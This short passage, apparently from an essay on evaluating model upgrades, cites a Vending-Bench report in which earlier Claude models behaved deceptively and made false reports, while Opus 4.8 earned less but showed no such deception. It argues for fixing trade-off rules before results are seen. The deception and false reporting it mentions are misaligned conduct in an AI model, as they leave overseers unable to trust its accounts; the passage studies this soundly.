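Improvements can also come with losses. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors in the same kind of simulation, but that Andon Labs found none of their deceptive behaviour. The refund standard would reject a similar candidate if it completed too few tasks, even if it were much more honest. The shop could write an exception in advance, such as accepting a 5-point loss in task completion if false reports fall by half. If the shop writes the exception after seeing the results, a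 team that wants the new model can describe almost any change as an improvement.
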